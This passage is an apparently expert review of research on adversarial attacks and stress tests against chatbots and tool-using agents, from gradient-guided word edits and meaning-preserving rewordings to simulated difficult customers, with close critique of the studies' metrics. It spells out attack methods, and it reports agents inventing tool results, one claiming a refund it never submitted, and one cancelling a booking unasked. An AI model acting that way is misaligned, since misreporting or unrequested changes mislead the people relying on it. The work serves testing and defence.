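In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, He and Glass (2018) drew up a list of hostile replies and used full access to the chatbots to search for messages that would produce them. When the chatbots always chose the most probable next word, the search found no such messages for chatbots trained on Ubuntu support or telephone conversations. For chatbots trained on film subtitles, which contain plenty of hostile lines, it found messages that produced 3% to 6.6% of the list. The same search found messages for 65% to 83% of ordinary replies that the Ubuntu chatbots were known to give, so the failures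 were probably not due to a poor search.

The result is less comforting for chatbots that pick each word at random in proportion to its probability. For 19% to 61% of the hostile replies, depending on the chatbot, He and Glass found a fairly natural message that made the reply's words, on average, at least as probable as those of a typical recorded reply.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Say What I Want*, and Liu, Derr and colleagues (2020), in *Chat as Expected*, relied only on the chatbot's replies. They counted a success when the reply was similar enough to the chosen one, so the success rate depended on the similarity threshold. In the 2020 experiments, a threshold of 0.5 gave success rates of 85% to 100%. But when people had written the chosen replies, the original messages already drew replies with an average similarity of 0.44 to 0.57, so success at 0.5 shows very little. At 0.8,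 the search succeeded for only 34.5% of the shortest replies in an easier set, which the chatbot had written in answer to other messages. Replies written by people were harder to obtain in both studies.

Making a chatbot give one particular reply is much harder than making it give a worse one, because there are many ways to answer badly. DGSlow, the 2023 attack on persona chatbots, only has to make the reply worse.

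### How DGSlow chooses its edits

Li and colleagues gave DGSlow two objectives. The first is to make the reference reply improbable. The program feeds the altered message *x′* to the chatbot along with the persona *c* and the history *h*, then reads off the probability of each token *r*ₜ of the reference reply, given the tokens before it. It tries to lower the sum of their logarithms:

*L*(reference) = Σ log *p*(*r*ₜ | *c*, *h*, *x′*, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁)

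The second objective is a long reply. A chatbot stops writing when it produces an end marker, a special token that the user never sees. At every position in the reply, the program compares the end marker's raw score with the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probability, and tries to lower the difference:

*L*(stop) = Σ (score of end marker − average score) + max(0, 0.7 − *ρ*(*x*, *x′*))

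The last term is a penalty that applies once the altered message's similarity to the original, *ρ*, falls below 0.7.

Each objective has its own gradient, and the two may point to different edits. DGSlow takes a weighted sum of the two gradients, using non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. Suppose the gradients are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 1. The weights are then 0.1 and 0.9, and a small step along the combined gradient improves both objectives by the same amount. With equal weights, a small step along the combined gradient would improve the first objective nine times as much as the second. If the shortest combination has length zero, no small step improves both objectives, and the search has reached a Pareto-stationary point.

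The program uses the combined gradient to choose which words to replace. For each word, it averages the gradient over all the numbers that represent the word inside the model, then starts with the words that have the highest averages. If the program does exactly this, it can overlook an important word, because large positive and negative values cancel out.

The program blanks out a word near the top of the ranking and has BERT, a model trained to fill gaps in text, propose 50 replacements. It then removes opposites using WordNet, a dictionary of relations between words. Many of BERT's proposals fit the sentence but differ in meaning from the original word. If the sentence is "I love salmon", BERT could propose "beef", and this filter wouldn't remove it because it isn't the opposite of "salmon".

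A grammar checker must then find fewer errors in the altered message than in the original. Li and colleagues presumably mean no more errors than the original, because otherwise an error-free message could never be altered. The cosine similarity between the two messages must also exceed 0.7.

### Scoring and searching

DGSlow scores the messages that pass by dividing the length of the chatbot's reply by the summed probabilities of the reference reply's tokens:

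fitness = length of reply / Σ *p*(*r*ₜ | *c*, *h*, *x′*, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁)

Here are two invented candidates, with a reference reply of four tokens.

| Candidate | Reply length | Probabilities of the reference tokens | Sum | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.6 | 11.25 |
| B | 24 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 | 2.5 | 9.6 |

Candidate B produces the longer reply, but candidate A has the higher fitness because it makes the reference reply less likely. Doubling the length of the reply raises the fitness as much as halving the sum does, so a candidate can win by producing a long reply, even if that reply is sensible.

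Adding the probabilities can also give the higher fitness to an edit that makes the reference reply more likely. The chance that a chatbot writes a whole reply is the product of the token probabilities, so one very improbable token makes the whole reply improbable. Suppose one edit gives the four tokens of the reference reply probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, another gives each of them 0.5, and both draw replies of the same length. The second edit has the smaller sum and so the higher fitness, but it leaves the chatbot about 86 times as likely to write the reference reply as the first edit does. The gradient avoids this problem because it is calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities.

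The search runs for at most five rounds and changes one word per round. After each round it keeps two candidates and continues from them. Li and colleagues call the search adaptive, because a formula decides whether to keep the fittest candidates or random ones. In round *t* of *T*, the program computes

*ξ* = (*t* − 1)/(*T* − 1) × e^(*q* − 1)

where *q* is the average similarity of the valid candidates to the original message. It chooses at random if *ξ* is above 0.5 and otherwise takes the fittest.

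With the published settings, however, the formula always leads to the same decisions. In round 3 of 5, the first factor is 0.5 and the second can't exceed 1, so the program takes the fittest candidates in each of the first three rounds. In round 4, the first factor is 0.75. Every valid candidate has a similarity above 0.7, which puts *ξ* above 0.55, so the program always chooses at random in rounds 4 and 5. This may be why, in a comparison on BART, the adaptive rule raised the success rate by only 0.04 to 2.65 percentage points over always taking the fittest candidates.

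### What the attack did to three chatbots

The three chatbots are dialogpt-small (117 million parameters), bart-base (139 million) and t5-small (60 million). Li and colleagues drew 100 conversations of five to eight turns from each of four collections. Among these, ConvAI2 contains small talk like that in Persona Chat, Blended Skill Talk mixes several conversational skills, and EmpatheticDialogues contains conversations about emotional situations.

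The table shows four of the twelve pairings. The "Padding alone" column was calculated for this report as a comparison. It shows roughly what BLEU would have been if the chatbot had written its usual reply and then added enough non-matching words to reach the new length.

| Chatbot and collection | Length in tokens | BLEU | Padding alone | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, Blended Skill Talk | 16.05 → 25.54 | 14.54 → 9.14 | 9.1 | 71.43% |
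| DialoGPT, Persona Chat | 15.22 → 25.72 | 18.44 → 15.68 | 10.9 | 70.00% |
| BART, EmpatheticDialogues | 14.69 → 34.28 | 8.04 → 4.22 | 3.4 | 98.36% |
| T5, EmpatheticDialogues | 15.20 → 38.82 | 7.73 → 4.02 | 3.0 | 94.16% |

The replies grew by more than half in all twelve pairings and more than doubled in seven. The effect on BLEU is much less impressive, since padding alone can lower the score. On Blended Skill Talk, DialoGPT's score fell by almost exactly as much as padding would lower it, and in ten of the other eleven pairings the score fell by less than padding would predict. BLEU also penalises replies shorter than the reference, so some replies may have gained from the extra length. These scores therefore give no clear sign that the part of the reply the chatbot would have written anyway got worse.

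Any fall in the combined score counts as a success, so the success rates of 71.43% and 70.00% are similar even though BLEU fell by 37% in the first case and 15% in the second. The same problem appeared when Li and colleagues varied how many candidates the search kept after each round. Keeping five instead of one raised the success rate only from 46.98% to 49.32%, while average BLEU fell from 13.06 to 9.03.

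The samples also seem to be small. The success rates of six attacks on DialoGPT with Blended Skill Talk are all multiples of 1/56, which suggests that each rate covers only 56 messages. If so, the 71.43% is 40 successes, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. On Persona Chat, the rates are multiples of 1/60, so DGSlow's 70% would differ by only two messages from the 66.67% for NMTSloth, an older attack on translation systems that targets only output length.

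DGSlow's lead over the attacks that ignore length is more convincing. Four attacks that aim only at the reference reply's probability succeeded 30% to 39% of the time against DialoGPT on Blended Skill Talk, while NMTSloth succeeded 55% of the time. Most of DGSlow's success evidently comes from length. Against BART, a version that pursued only length succeeded 46% of the time on Blended Skill Talk and 90% on EmpatheticDialogues, and adding the probability objective raised these figures to 48% and 98%.

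### Messages crafted against one chatbot and sent to another

In a test on EmpatheticDialogues, Li and colleagues also sent messages crafted against each chatbot to the other two. Between 47% and 67% of these transfers succeeded. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the three chatbots share weaknesses, and suggest that pursuing two objectives helps the attack find those weaknesses.

| Tested on | Crafted against | Length in tokens | BLEU | Success rate |
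|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | BART | 14.47 → 20.35 | 9.24 → 8.53 | 55.81% |
| DialoGPT | T5 | 14.47 → 19.02 | 9.24 → 9.18 | 47.50% |
| BART | DialoGPT | 14.69 → 25.73 | 8.04 → 7.84 | 67.27% |
| BART | T5 | 14.69 → 24.71 | 8.04 → 7.91 | 63.93% |
| T5 | DialoGPT | 15.20 → 23.89 | 7.73 → 7.70 | 47.27% |
| T5 | BART | 15.20 → 24.20 | 7.73 → 7.72 | 52.46% |

The attack also made the new chatbots' replies longer, but the loss of accuracy mostly didn't transfer. T5's replies to the borrowed messages had almost the same BLEU score as its ordinary replies, and its ROUGE-L and METEOR scores hardly changed. Harmless rewording would also produce a success rate near 50% with no change in the average score.

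This result is discouraging for a tester who has access only to a commercial assistant's replies. The borrowed messages would probably have to do more than lengthen the replies before users noticed a problem.

### Why a longer reply is often a less relevant one

A persona chatbot usually stops once it has answered the message. If the attack makes the end marker less likely, the chatbot has to keep writing after its answer, and the most readily available material is its persona and the conversation history. In the fish conversation, DialoGPT's reply moved from food to IRC, the chat system mentioned in its persona. One turn later, its reply to an altered message about fish and tall parents also ended with IRC, asking whether "you guys" like to talk a lot on it.

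Each word a chatbot writes also depends on the words it has already written, so a strange phrase early in a reply makes further strange phrases more likely. In the reply about tall parents, the chatbot writes that they are "over meaning feet" and then becomes incoherent. An attack that lengthens replies gives the chatbot more chances to make this kind of mistake.

The padding calculation shows a separate effect on the score, which is easy to confuse with these effects on the conversation. Li and colleagues describe the longer replies as typically irrelevant and repetitive, but they measured only length and overlap with the reference. The appendix gives model sizes, METEOR scores and success rates by number of rounds. The study has no human ratings of the replies, which could have settled how much of the measured damage came from worse replies. Nobody checked whether the altered messages still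 meant the same thing.

### What the published examples look like

The paper's example conversation about fish contains three altered messages. One, "Let's think about food", is at most a little stiff. In another, "I eat pretty much only fish" became "I take pretty much only fish", which a fluent speaker wouldn't write. In the third, the user explains how to prepare salmon, and "some rosemary" became "little rosemary", which changes the advice from adding rosemary to going easy on it. All three messages presumably passed the grammar and similarity checks.

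The third example isn't clearly a successful attack. DialoGPT responded to the original salmon recipe by saying that it wasn't sure what to eat and wasn't a big fish fan, although two turns earlier it had said that it loves fish. It responded to the altered recipe by saying that it sounded wonderful, asking which side dishes the user likes and mentioning asparagus fried in olive oil. The second reply is longer and probably further from the reference reply, but most people would prefer it in a conversation.

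The experiment also can't show whether the damage accumulates, because Li and colleagues restored the recorded history before every turn. The remark about "meaning feet" therefore couldn't disrupt the rest of the conversation, and the user never got to help the chatbot recover.

The attacker also has an unrealistic advantage, because DGSlow needs a reference reply for both its gradient and its fitness score, and a live conversation doesn't have one. An attacker could substitute the chatbot's own reply to the original message, but the search would then push the chatbot away from that reply, which might help the user if the reply was bad.

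The results are hard to apply today mainly because the chatbots are tiny by current standards and their ordinary replies were already weak, as the sudden dislike of fish shows. The study is good evidence that small edits found using gradients can lengthen the replies of such models.

### Rewordings that must keep the meaning

More recent attacks replace the similarity check with a stricter requirement. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question that asks for the value of *p* in 24 = 2*p*. Changing the 2 to a 3 barely alters the sentence but changes the answer. *SECA* therefore requires the two versions of a question to be equivalent, meaning that each must imply the other. The "little rosemary" edit would fail this test, but "If doubling the value of *p* results in 24, what is *p*?" passes, although it shares few words with the original algebra question.

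SECA searches for a rewording of a multiple-choice question that makes a language model give a chosen wrong answer. GPT-4.1-Nano generates rewordings. SECA keeps the ones that make the wrong answer more probable than the best rewording so far does, and a stronger model, GPT-4.1-Mini, checks that they add no information, omit nothing essential and have the same correct answer as the original. SECA then repeats the process from the best rewordings that pass both tests. It needs the attacked model's probabilities for the possible answers but not its gradients, so it also works on some commercial models.

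Liang and colleagues used 347 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from science to the arts. They chose questions for which every target model gave the correct answer the highest probability. The targets were Qwen, Llama and GPT models, including GPT-4o-Mini. SECA succeeded more often than an older gradient-based attack that tends to produce gibberish, and nearly all its rewordings kept the original meaning. Longer rewordings with more varied vocabulary were more likely to cause errors.

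This is better evidence of over-sensitivity than the DGSlow results, because a multiple-choice question has one correct answer, so a change from right to wrong is real damage. But a model that gave the correct answer only a slight lead would probably get some questions wrong after any rewording, so the success rate needs a control group of random harmless rewordings, as DGSlow's does. Even if the checker wrongly approves only one rewording in a hundred, the search tends to select it, because a rewording that changes the question is likely to be among the most damaging. Liang and colleagues found strong agreement between their automated graders and human annotators, which reduces this worry. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a single exam question is very different from a conversation.

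### Faithfulness to supplied documents

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), who also developed StressSim, applied the same requirement in a setting closer to dialogue. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* tested models that answer questions from supplied documents, as a customer service assistant might answer from a company's handbook. The attacker could reword only the question, and the model received the same documents for every wording. An answer counted as bad if the documents didn't support it.

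The documents here, like the dialogue history in DGSlow, are fixed text that should keep the reply on course. The results suggest that such text offers chatbots limited protection from small edits, even when it contains the answer and should therefore help most. Across three datasets, five open models and five closed ones, rewordings substantially reduced how faithfully the models used the documents, by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini.

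Sharma and colleagues adapted several existing attacks, two of which resemble DGSlow. These two replace individual words with suggestions from BERT and discard candidates that are too dissimilar to the original. Unlike DGSlow, they end with a language model judging whether the original and altered questions imply each other. A rewording that fails this check doesn't count as a success, however much it damaged the answer. Checking equivalence at every step would take too much computation for attacks that produce thousands of candidates.

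These two attacks push the model towards replying "Unable to answer". That reply is useless if the documents contain the answer, but it is a much milder fault than an invented fact. A customer can ask again after being told that the handbook doesn't cover refunds, but may rely on a wrong refund deadline. A single faithfulness score can combine both kinds of fault.

In another of the attacks, a language model rewrites the question repeatedly. A judge scores each answer against five criteria for hallucination, and a second judge checks that the question still means the same. The reward is

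*R* = hallucination score − *λ*(1 − equivalence)

Equivalence is 1 if the rewording keeps the original meaning and 0 if it doesn't. Because *λ* is large, a rewording that changes the meaning scores badly even if the answer fails all five criteria. However, the rewriting model's instructions are hard to reconcile with this rule, because they suggest introducing ambiguity and adding subtle hints about the context. An ambiguous question isn't really equivalent to a clear one, and a model that answers the other reading may not have made a mistake.

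The smallest change in the study appends at most three tokens to the question. Sharma and colleagues treat these tokens as meaningless and use them to test how sensitive a model is to irrelevant text. They caution that the results aren't strictly comparable with those for reworded questions. They also cite a 2025 study by Mamta and Cocarascu, which found that language models are still sensitive to word and single-character changes that preserve meaning. So the over-sensitivity that Niu and Bansal found in 2018 hasn't disappeared, although newer models are far better at answering the unaltered question.

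The effect on ordinary users is harder to judge. The 50% figure is the largest drop for one model, so it is a poor guide to the typical drop. Sharma and colleagues describe their method as establishing a lower bound on faithfulness, but a longer search might find a worse wording. Ordinary users don't search for the worst wording, so they will probably get more faithful answers than the attack did.

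A company could estimate the ordinary risk by collecting many ways its customers ask the same thing and comparing the answers. If 1% of these wordings lead to a wrong answer, an attack that tries hundreds of them will probably find one, so its success rate will be close to 100%.

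## Letting the simulated person run the whole conversation

A program that plays the person for the whole conversation can do more than spoil a single reply, which is all a program that controls one message can do. It can respond to what the chatbot has just written, hold back a detail until it causes trouble, or build on a mistake from three turns earlier. It can also more easily make the chatbot fail by making the task impossible, such as by never giving the date of travel, so its designer has to make the simulated person difficult while keeping the task possible.

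### A bargaining partner that chooses its moment

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues attacked agents that bargain over books, hats and balls. Each agent has private values for the items that add up to 10 points. The two agents talk for up to ten turns, then each claims its items. If the claims conflict, both get nothing. One target had learned only to imitate human negotiators, and a stronger one had then trained further with reinforcement learning, using its score as the reward.

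The black-box attacker saw only the target's final claims. It was also trained by reinforcement learning, with its own score minus the target's as the reward. Against the stronger target, it scored 2.32 points more on average. In one game it wrote "take book you get rest". A person would have asked who was getting the book, but the target answered "deal" and claimed only the book, worth 2 points to it, which left the attacker with items worth 9.

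The white-box attacker started from an ordinary sentence and replaced up to two words, looking for a version that made the target stop bargaining and then claim a poor share. "I need the balls and fine book" left one target with nothing. If the attacker found no such sentence, it looked for one that made the target lower its demands. If that also failed, it spoke normally and tried again on its next turn. This attacker finished 5.78 points ahead.

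Most of the damage came from one well-chosen sentence, and its timing mattered less. An attacker that always attacked at the first opportunity, using only sentences that ended the bargaining, still finished 5.52 points ahead. But the sentence had to suit the game in progress. When Cheng and colleagues reused closing sentences from successful attacks in other games, the attacker finished 1.19 points behind the stronger target, because the values and the earlier conversation were different.

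The headline fall in the stronger target's average lead, from 2.68 points to −5.76, compares scores against two different opponents. The 2.68 was against the weaker, imitation-trained agent. Against an unattacked copy of itself, the target led by 0.05, as one would expect of equals, so the attack reduced its lead by about 5.8 points, not 8.4.

These targets were small networks that dealt only with books, hats and balls. They used separate modules for talking and for claiming items, so an agent could agree to one split and claim another. Much newer agents show a similar gap between words and actions.

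### Four difficult customers who still want a ticket

Shim and colleagues' simulator starts from an ordinary simulated customer, in which GPT-4.1-mini receives a goal, some instructions and the conversation so far, and writes the next message. Before the conversation starts, the program splits the goal into pieces of information, such as the day of the train or the number of passengers. A tracker crosses off each piece as the customer mentions it. If the customer tries to leave before mentioning every piece, the program adds the missing ones to the last message. Another check stops the customer from leaving straight after saying "yes, go ahead", before the agent can make the booking.

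Shim and colleagues then add one of four behaviours, which they drew from marketing research and logs of real chats:

- For unavailable requests, a language model adds three wishes that the agent's tools can't satisfy, such as a pet-friendly guesthouse or a train with wheelchair access.
- For digression, the customer adds remarks or questions that suit a randomly chosen persona, and complains if the agent ignores them.
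- Impatience starts when the agent reports a failure, or when the customer has supplied everything and still has no result. Each such event makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the customer stays cynical.
- For incomplete messages, the program rewrites the customer's words in the style of terse messages from real logs, or cuts them off halfway. The tracker treats any lost details as unsent, so the customer has to give them again.

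A final check tests whether the finished conversation contains every piece of information, and the program reruns any conversation that fails. Of 1,230 sampled conversations, only 3% failed, and about half of those failures were errors in the check, such as failing to match "Wi-Fi" with internet access.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed. The first figure in each cell is for 89 MultiWOZ bookings that span several services, and the second is for 157 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Each figure is an average over four runs per task.

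| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 / 45.5 | 89.3 / 41.7 | 89.3 / 39.5 | 90.7 / 45.1 | 88.2 / 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 / 12.0 | 16.9 / 10.0 | 9.8 / 6.8 | 26.7 / 8.8 | 14.7 / 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235b | 77.8 / 41.4 | 62.4 / 36.8 | 57.3 / 32.3 | 69.4 / 37.6 | 69.9 / 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30b | 48.3 / 27.9 | 47.2 / 26.6 | 27.2 / 20.4 | 41.0 / 24.8 | 26.1 / 30.1 |
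| Llama-3.1-70b | 62.6 / 21.8 | 54.8 / 18.5 | 49.4 / 14.7 | 47.5 / 17.8 | 48.6 / 16.4 |

Digression lowered scores the most. Shim and colleagues put the average loss at 29.1% relative to each agent's score with a cooperative customer. In percentage points, the average loss is 10.7. GPT-4.1-nano raises the relative average because it could barely do the bookings even with a cooperative customer, so its fall from 23.6 to 9.8 counts as a 58% loss. Without that model, the average relative loss is about 24%. Across all five models, the average relative loss is about 18% for incomplete messages, 12% for unavailable requests and 11% for impatience.

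GPT-4.1-mini coped well with each of these customers, but not with every combination. On MultiWOZ, digression alone lowered its score by 3.4 points and incomplete messages alone by 4.5. A customer who did both lowered it by 16.6 points, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. Shim and colleagues consider this combination relatively rare, since incomplete messages come from typed chat, while digressions are more likely in online posts or face to face. When they only described the two behaviours in the simulator's prompt, without the extra modules, GPT-4.1-mini still completed 87.6% of the bookings, so prompting alone evidently doesn't make the simulated customer very difficult.

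The pattern also depends on the task. On ColBench, where the agent writes a Python function for the user, digression and incomplete messages again lowered performance. On questions from MINT, where the user and agent work on the problem together, GPT-4.1-mini scored slightly higher with a digressing user than with a cooperative one.

### How the agents failed

In the MultiWOZ tests, the agent had to look up how each booking tool works before using it. When a customer asked for something no tool could provide, such as seat selection, some agents kept looking up the same instructions. GPT-4.1-mini's repeated look-ups rose from 0.02 to 0.57 per conversation. Each look-up used up a step, and an agent failed the task after 30 steps. GPT-4.1-nano ran out of steps in 15% of conversations with cooperative customers and 26% of those with unavailable requests.

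Qwen3-235b rarely repeated a look-up, but instead invented results, writing what a tool might have returned without calling it. It did this 0.33 times per MultiWOZ conversation with a cooperative customer and 1.13 times when the customer asked for something unavailable. The rate was nearly as high when the customer digressed, at 1.01, so the fault isn't specific to impossible requests. The other four agents almost never invented results.

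Incomplete messages led agents to a different kind of invention, calling real tools with made-up settings. Qwen3-30b did this 4.78 times per MultiWOZ conversation with cooperative customers and 6.44 times with terse ones. On τ-bench, where the agent has the full instructions for every tool from the start, the fault nearly disappeared, and GPT-4.1-mini performed almost as well when messages were incomplete. Part of the weakness therefore comes from how the tester connected the agent to its tools.

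Agents tended to lose track of the task when customers digressed. Over 628 τ-bench conversations, the number of times GPT-4.1-mini left out a required command rose from 176 to 243. GPT-4.1-nano often ignored the small talk, so customers complained, and the complaints took up more steps. It ran out of steps in 44% of its MultiWOZ conversations with these customers.

The step limit explains only part of the gap between digressing and cooperative customers. When Shim and colleagues raised it to 50, Qwen3-30b completed 34.6% of bookings with digressing customers instead of 27.2%, which closed a little over a third of the gap.

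Shim and colleagues' account of impatience is less convincing. All five agents apologised far more to angry customers, and the researchers argue that the apologies delayed the task and provoked more anger. But GPT-4.1-mini's share of apologetic messages rose from 1% to 14% and its MultiWOZ score fell by only 2 points, while Qwen3-235b's share rose from 2% to 12% and its score fell by 8.4. If apologies hurt performance by using up steps, a higher step limit should have helped, but Qwen3-30b completed 41.0% of bookings with impatient customers under both the original limit and the higher one. Excessive apology may be a symptom of an agent failing at the task rather than the cause.

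The agents in these tests also could not hand the customer over to a human. They could in an earlier trial, and GPT-4.1-mini did so in 17 of 240 conversations with cooperative customers and 87 of 240 with impatient ones. Shim and colleagues removed the option because agents used it so much. A company might want its agent to hand an angry customer over to a human, in which case the impatience results describe a harsher situation than its agent would face.

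### Searching for the worst valid customer

A handwritten list of behaviours covers only the difficulties that people thought to include. StressSim, the optimiser that Sharma and colleagues published in October 2026, searches for others. Its customer is simulated by three modules, all running on gpt-5.4-nano. A goal tracker splits the task into smaller goals and labels each one after every turn, for example as in progress, completed or failed. A planner uses the labels and the conversation to decide which details the customer gives next, what they ask, what tone they take, whether they introduce an error, and whether they leave. A writer turns this plan into a message without seeing the conversation.

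The search changes only the planner's instructions. These may not contain facts about the task, so the optimiser has to find tactics instead of memorising lines that happened to work. Each candidate set of instructions gets a score:

*R* = −(share of sub-tasks the agent completed) − *β*(1 − *C*)

*C* is 1 if the conversation is valid and 0 otherwise. For a conversation to be valid, the customer must supply or confirm every detail the task needs, and a language model must rate the customer as natural, consistent, willing to make progress, not too repetitive, and sincere about the goal.

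Sharma and colleagues set *β* to 5. If the agent completes one of four sub-tasks in a valid conversation, the instructions score −0.25. If it completes all four, they score −1. If it completes none because the customer withheld the order number, the conversation is invalid and they score −5. The search therefore ranks a valid customer who causes no failures above an invalid one who makes the agent fail every sub-task.

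Any *β* above 1 produces the same ranking, so its size shouldn't affect which candidates survive. Yet with kimi-k2.6 on MultiWOZ, pass^4 (the chance that four attempts all succeed) was 0.340 with *β* = 2 and 0.420 with *β* = 10. The language model that rewrites the instructions also receives the scores, so a bigger penalty might make its rewrites more cautious. The difference could equally be noise.

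The search begins with a seed set of instructions and several variants, each tested in one conversation with the agent. The highest-scoring valid candidates become parents, and a language model rewrites them using the agent's mistakes, the problems found in the validity check, and extracts from the conversation. Each new version is also tested in one conversation, and the best of the old and new candidates go into the next round. After four rounds and 20 conversations, the search keeps the best candidate for that task and that agent.

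One conversation is a weak test of a candidate instruction. With an ordinary simulated customer, gemini-3.8-flash failed 41% of its conversations on τ-bench retail, so a harmless instruction tested only once would often look harmful. The final scores are reliable only if they come from new conversations. Sharma and colleagues specify five independent valid conversations per task, which suggests new ones, but they don't explicitly say they excluded conversations from the search.

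Reusing failed conversations from the search could by itself explain the fall in pass^4, but not the fall in the plain success rate, pass@1. Suppose that for every retail task, one of the five conversations was a failure carried over from the search. The task's pass^4 would then be 0.2 if the other four conversations all succeeded and 0 otherwise. Even if the customer had no real effect, gemini-3.8-flash's pass^4 would drop from 0.320 to about 0.064, which is lower than the 0.100 that Sharma and colleagues report. Its pass@1 would drop from 0.588 to only about 0.470, and they report 0.384. The fall in pass@1 is therefore safer evidence that the customer has an effect.

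### How much damage the search did

| Benchmark | Agent | pass@1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.800 → 0.636 | 0.532 → 0.168 |
| MultiWOZ | kimi-k2.6 | 0.924 → 0.784 | 0.820 → 0.384 |
| MultiWOZ | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.940 → 0.856 | 0.916 → 0.620 |
| τ-bench retail | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.268 → 0.240 | 0.076 → 0.000 |
| τ-bench retail | kimi-k2.6 | 0.552 → 0.272 | 0.320 → 0.000 |
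| τ-bench retail | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.588 → 0.384 | 0.320 → 0.100 |
| τ-bench airline | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.096 → 0.104 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| τ-bench airline | kimi-k2.6 | 0.408 → 0.348 | 0.200 → 0.072 |
| τ-bench airline | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.380 → 0.288 | 0.244 → 0.076 |

Sharma and colleagues summarise these results as an average loss of 70%. That figure matches the average fall in pass^4 over the eight pairings that didn't start at zero. The average relative fall in pass@1 over all nine pairings is about 19%.

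Most of the difference comes from how success is measured. If the chance of success on every task fell by 19%, the chance of four successes in a row would fall by 57%, because 0.81⁴ is 0.43. Pass@1 is the right number for estimating the share of difficult customers who would leave without what they came for, and it falls considerably, but much less than the headline figure.

The search also worked against a frontier model. On retail tasks, instructions tuned against gpt-5.6-sol lowered its pass@1 from 0.480 to 0.332 and its pass^4 from 0.296 to 0.112. Instructions tuned against gpt-5.4-nano and gemini-3.8-flash had no clear effect on gpt-5.6-sol, leaving its pass^4 at 0.264 and 0.304. Instructions transferred better between the two smaller models. Those tuned against gpt-5.4-nano lowered gemini-3.8-flash's pass^4 from 0.320 to 0.184.

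The starting scores are oddly low. GPT-4o completed 61.2% of τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024, while gpt-5.6-sol, a far stronger model, completed 48.0% here with an ordinary customer. Sharma and colleagues ran every model at low reasoning effort to save money, used a sample of 50 tasks, and had the small gpt-5.4-nano play the customer. Any of these choices could have lowered the scores even with an ordinary customer. An agent with more time to reason might score higher at the start and lose less with a difficult customer, but the experiment didn't test this.

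### The tactics that survived

Sharma and colleagues used a language model to sort the winning instructions by type of tactic. The only tactic common on both benchmarks was holding something back until a certain stage of the conversation, which appeared in 48% of instructions for MultiWOZ and 34% for τ-bench. On MultiWOZ, half the instructions had the customer refer to earlier details indirectly, such as "the same day as the restaurant", and 36% had the customer choose by rank or comparison. On τ-bench, 18% had the customer deal with several items or orders at once, and 14% had the customer change their mind when it was time to confirm. Typos and fragments, which are standard in single-message attacks, appeared in only 10% of instructions for MultiWOZ and none for τ-bench.

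These figures count what the instructions contain, which may not be what made the agent fail. The cause is hard to identify even from the published conversations. In one, a customer books a table at the Lucky Star for Sunday at noon, then asks, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" The customer is now asking about a train but hasn't said so. The agent, gpt-5.4-nano, cancels the table and rebooks it for Monday at 17:00. It should have asked before cancelling anything, but a real customer would probably have objected on reading that the booking was now for Monday. The simulated customer keeps talking about trains.

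In another conversation, a customer wavers between returning a broken office chair and exchanging it, then picks a replacement. The agent confirms the right replacement in its message, but the command it sends exchanges the chair for itself. In a third, kimi-k2.6 reports that it has submitted a return, gives the refund amount and confirms where the refund will go, but it had only looked up the account and the order and never sent the return command. Shim and colleagues found the same fault in Qwen3-235b. A tester who read only the messages would have passed both conversations.

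The difficult customer may not have caused either failure. With an ordinary customer, gpt-5.4-nano failed 73% of its retail conversations and kimi-k2.6 failed 45%. For each example, a matched conversation with an ordinary customer would have helped show what the tactics added.

The search also missed a more damaging customer. Sharma and colleagues ran Shim and colleagues' four customers against the same agents, and on MultiWOZ all three agents completed fewer tasks with the one that asks for unavailable things than with StressSim's customer. Gemini-3.8-flash completed 65.2% of tasks with that customer and 85.6% with StressSim's. Sharma and colleagues point out that the hand-written customer was more often invalid at the first attempt, in 20% of conversations with gpt-5.4-nano and 16% with kimi-k2.6. But it was invalid in only 2% with gemini-3.8-flash, and they discarded invalid conversations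 before scoring.

A better explanation may be that StressSim has to keep the original goal, while the hand-written customer adds three wishes to it. An agent that picks a different hotel to satisfy one of those wishes could fail a check that expects the original booking. Whatever the reason, 20 conversations per task weren't enough to find the worst customer that passes the validity check.

### The same four customers a year later

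Both groups used these four customers, so the five models that Shim and colleagues tested in 2025 can be compared with the three in StressSim's main experiment in 2026. Averaging the published success rates gives these changes, in percentage points, relative to a cooperative customer.

| Behaviour | MultiWOZ, 2025 | MultiWOZ, 2026 | τ-bench, 2025 | τ-bench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable requests | −6.9 | −33.1 | −3.0 | −4.1 |
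| Digression | −14.4 | −1.7 | −7.0 | −0.5 |
| Impatience | −5.9 | −0.7 | −2.9 | +1.1 |
| Incomplete messages | −11.5 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.5 |

Small talk and anger had almost no effect on the newer models, although small talk had been the most damaging behaviour in 2025. Unavailable requests became much more damaging on MultiWOZ and stayed about the same on τ-bench.

The comparison is rough because the two groups used different samples of tasks and different models to play the customer. With so few pairings, a change of two or three points could also be chance. The 33-point loss is far too large to be chance, but it may be due as much to gpt-5.4-nano as to any new weakness in the agents, since that model may have pressed the impossible requests harder than GPT-4.1-mini had. The near disappearance of the digression effect is easier to believe, because it holds on both benchmarks and the strongest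 agent of 2025 already lost little to digressions on MultiWOZ.

### A request that arrives in pieces

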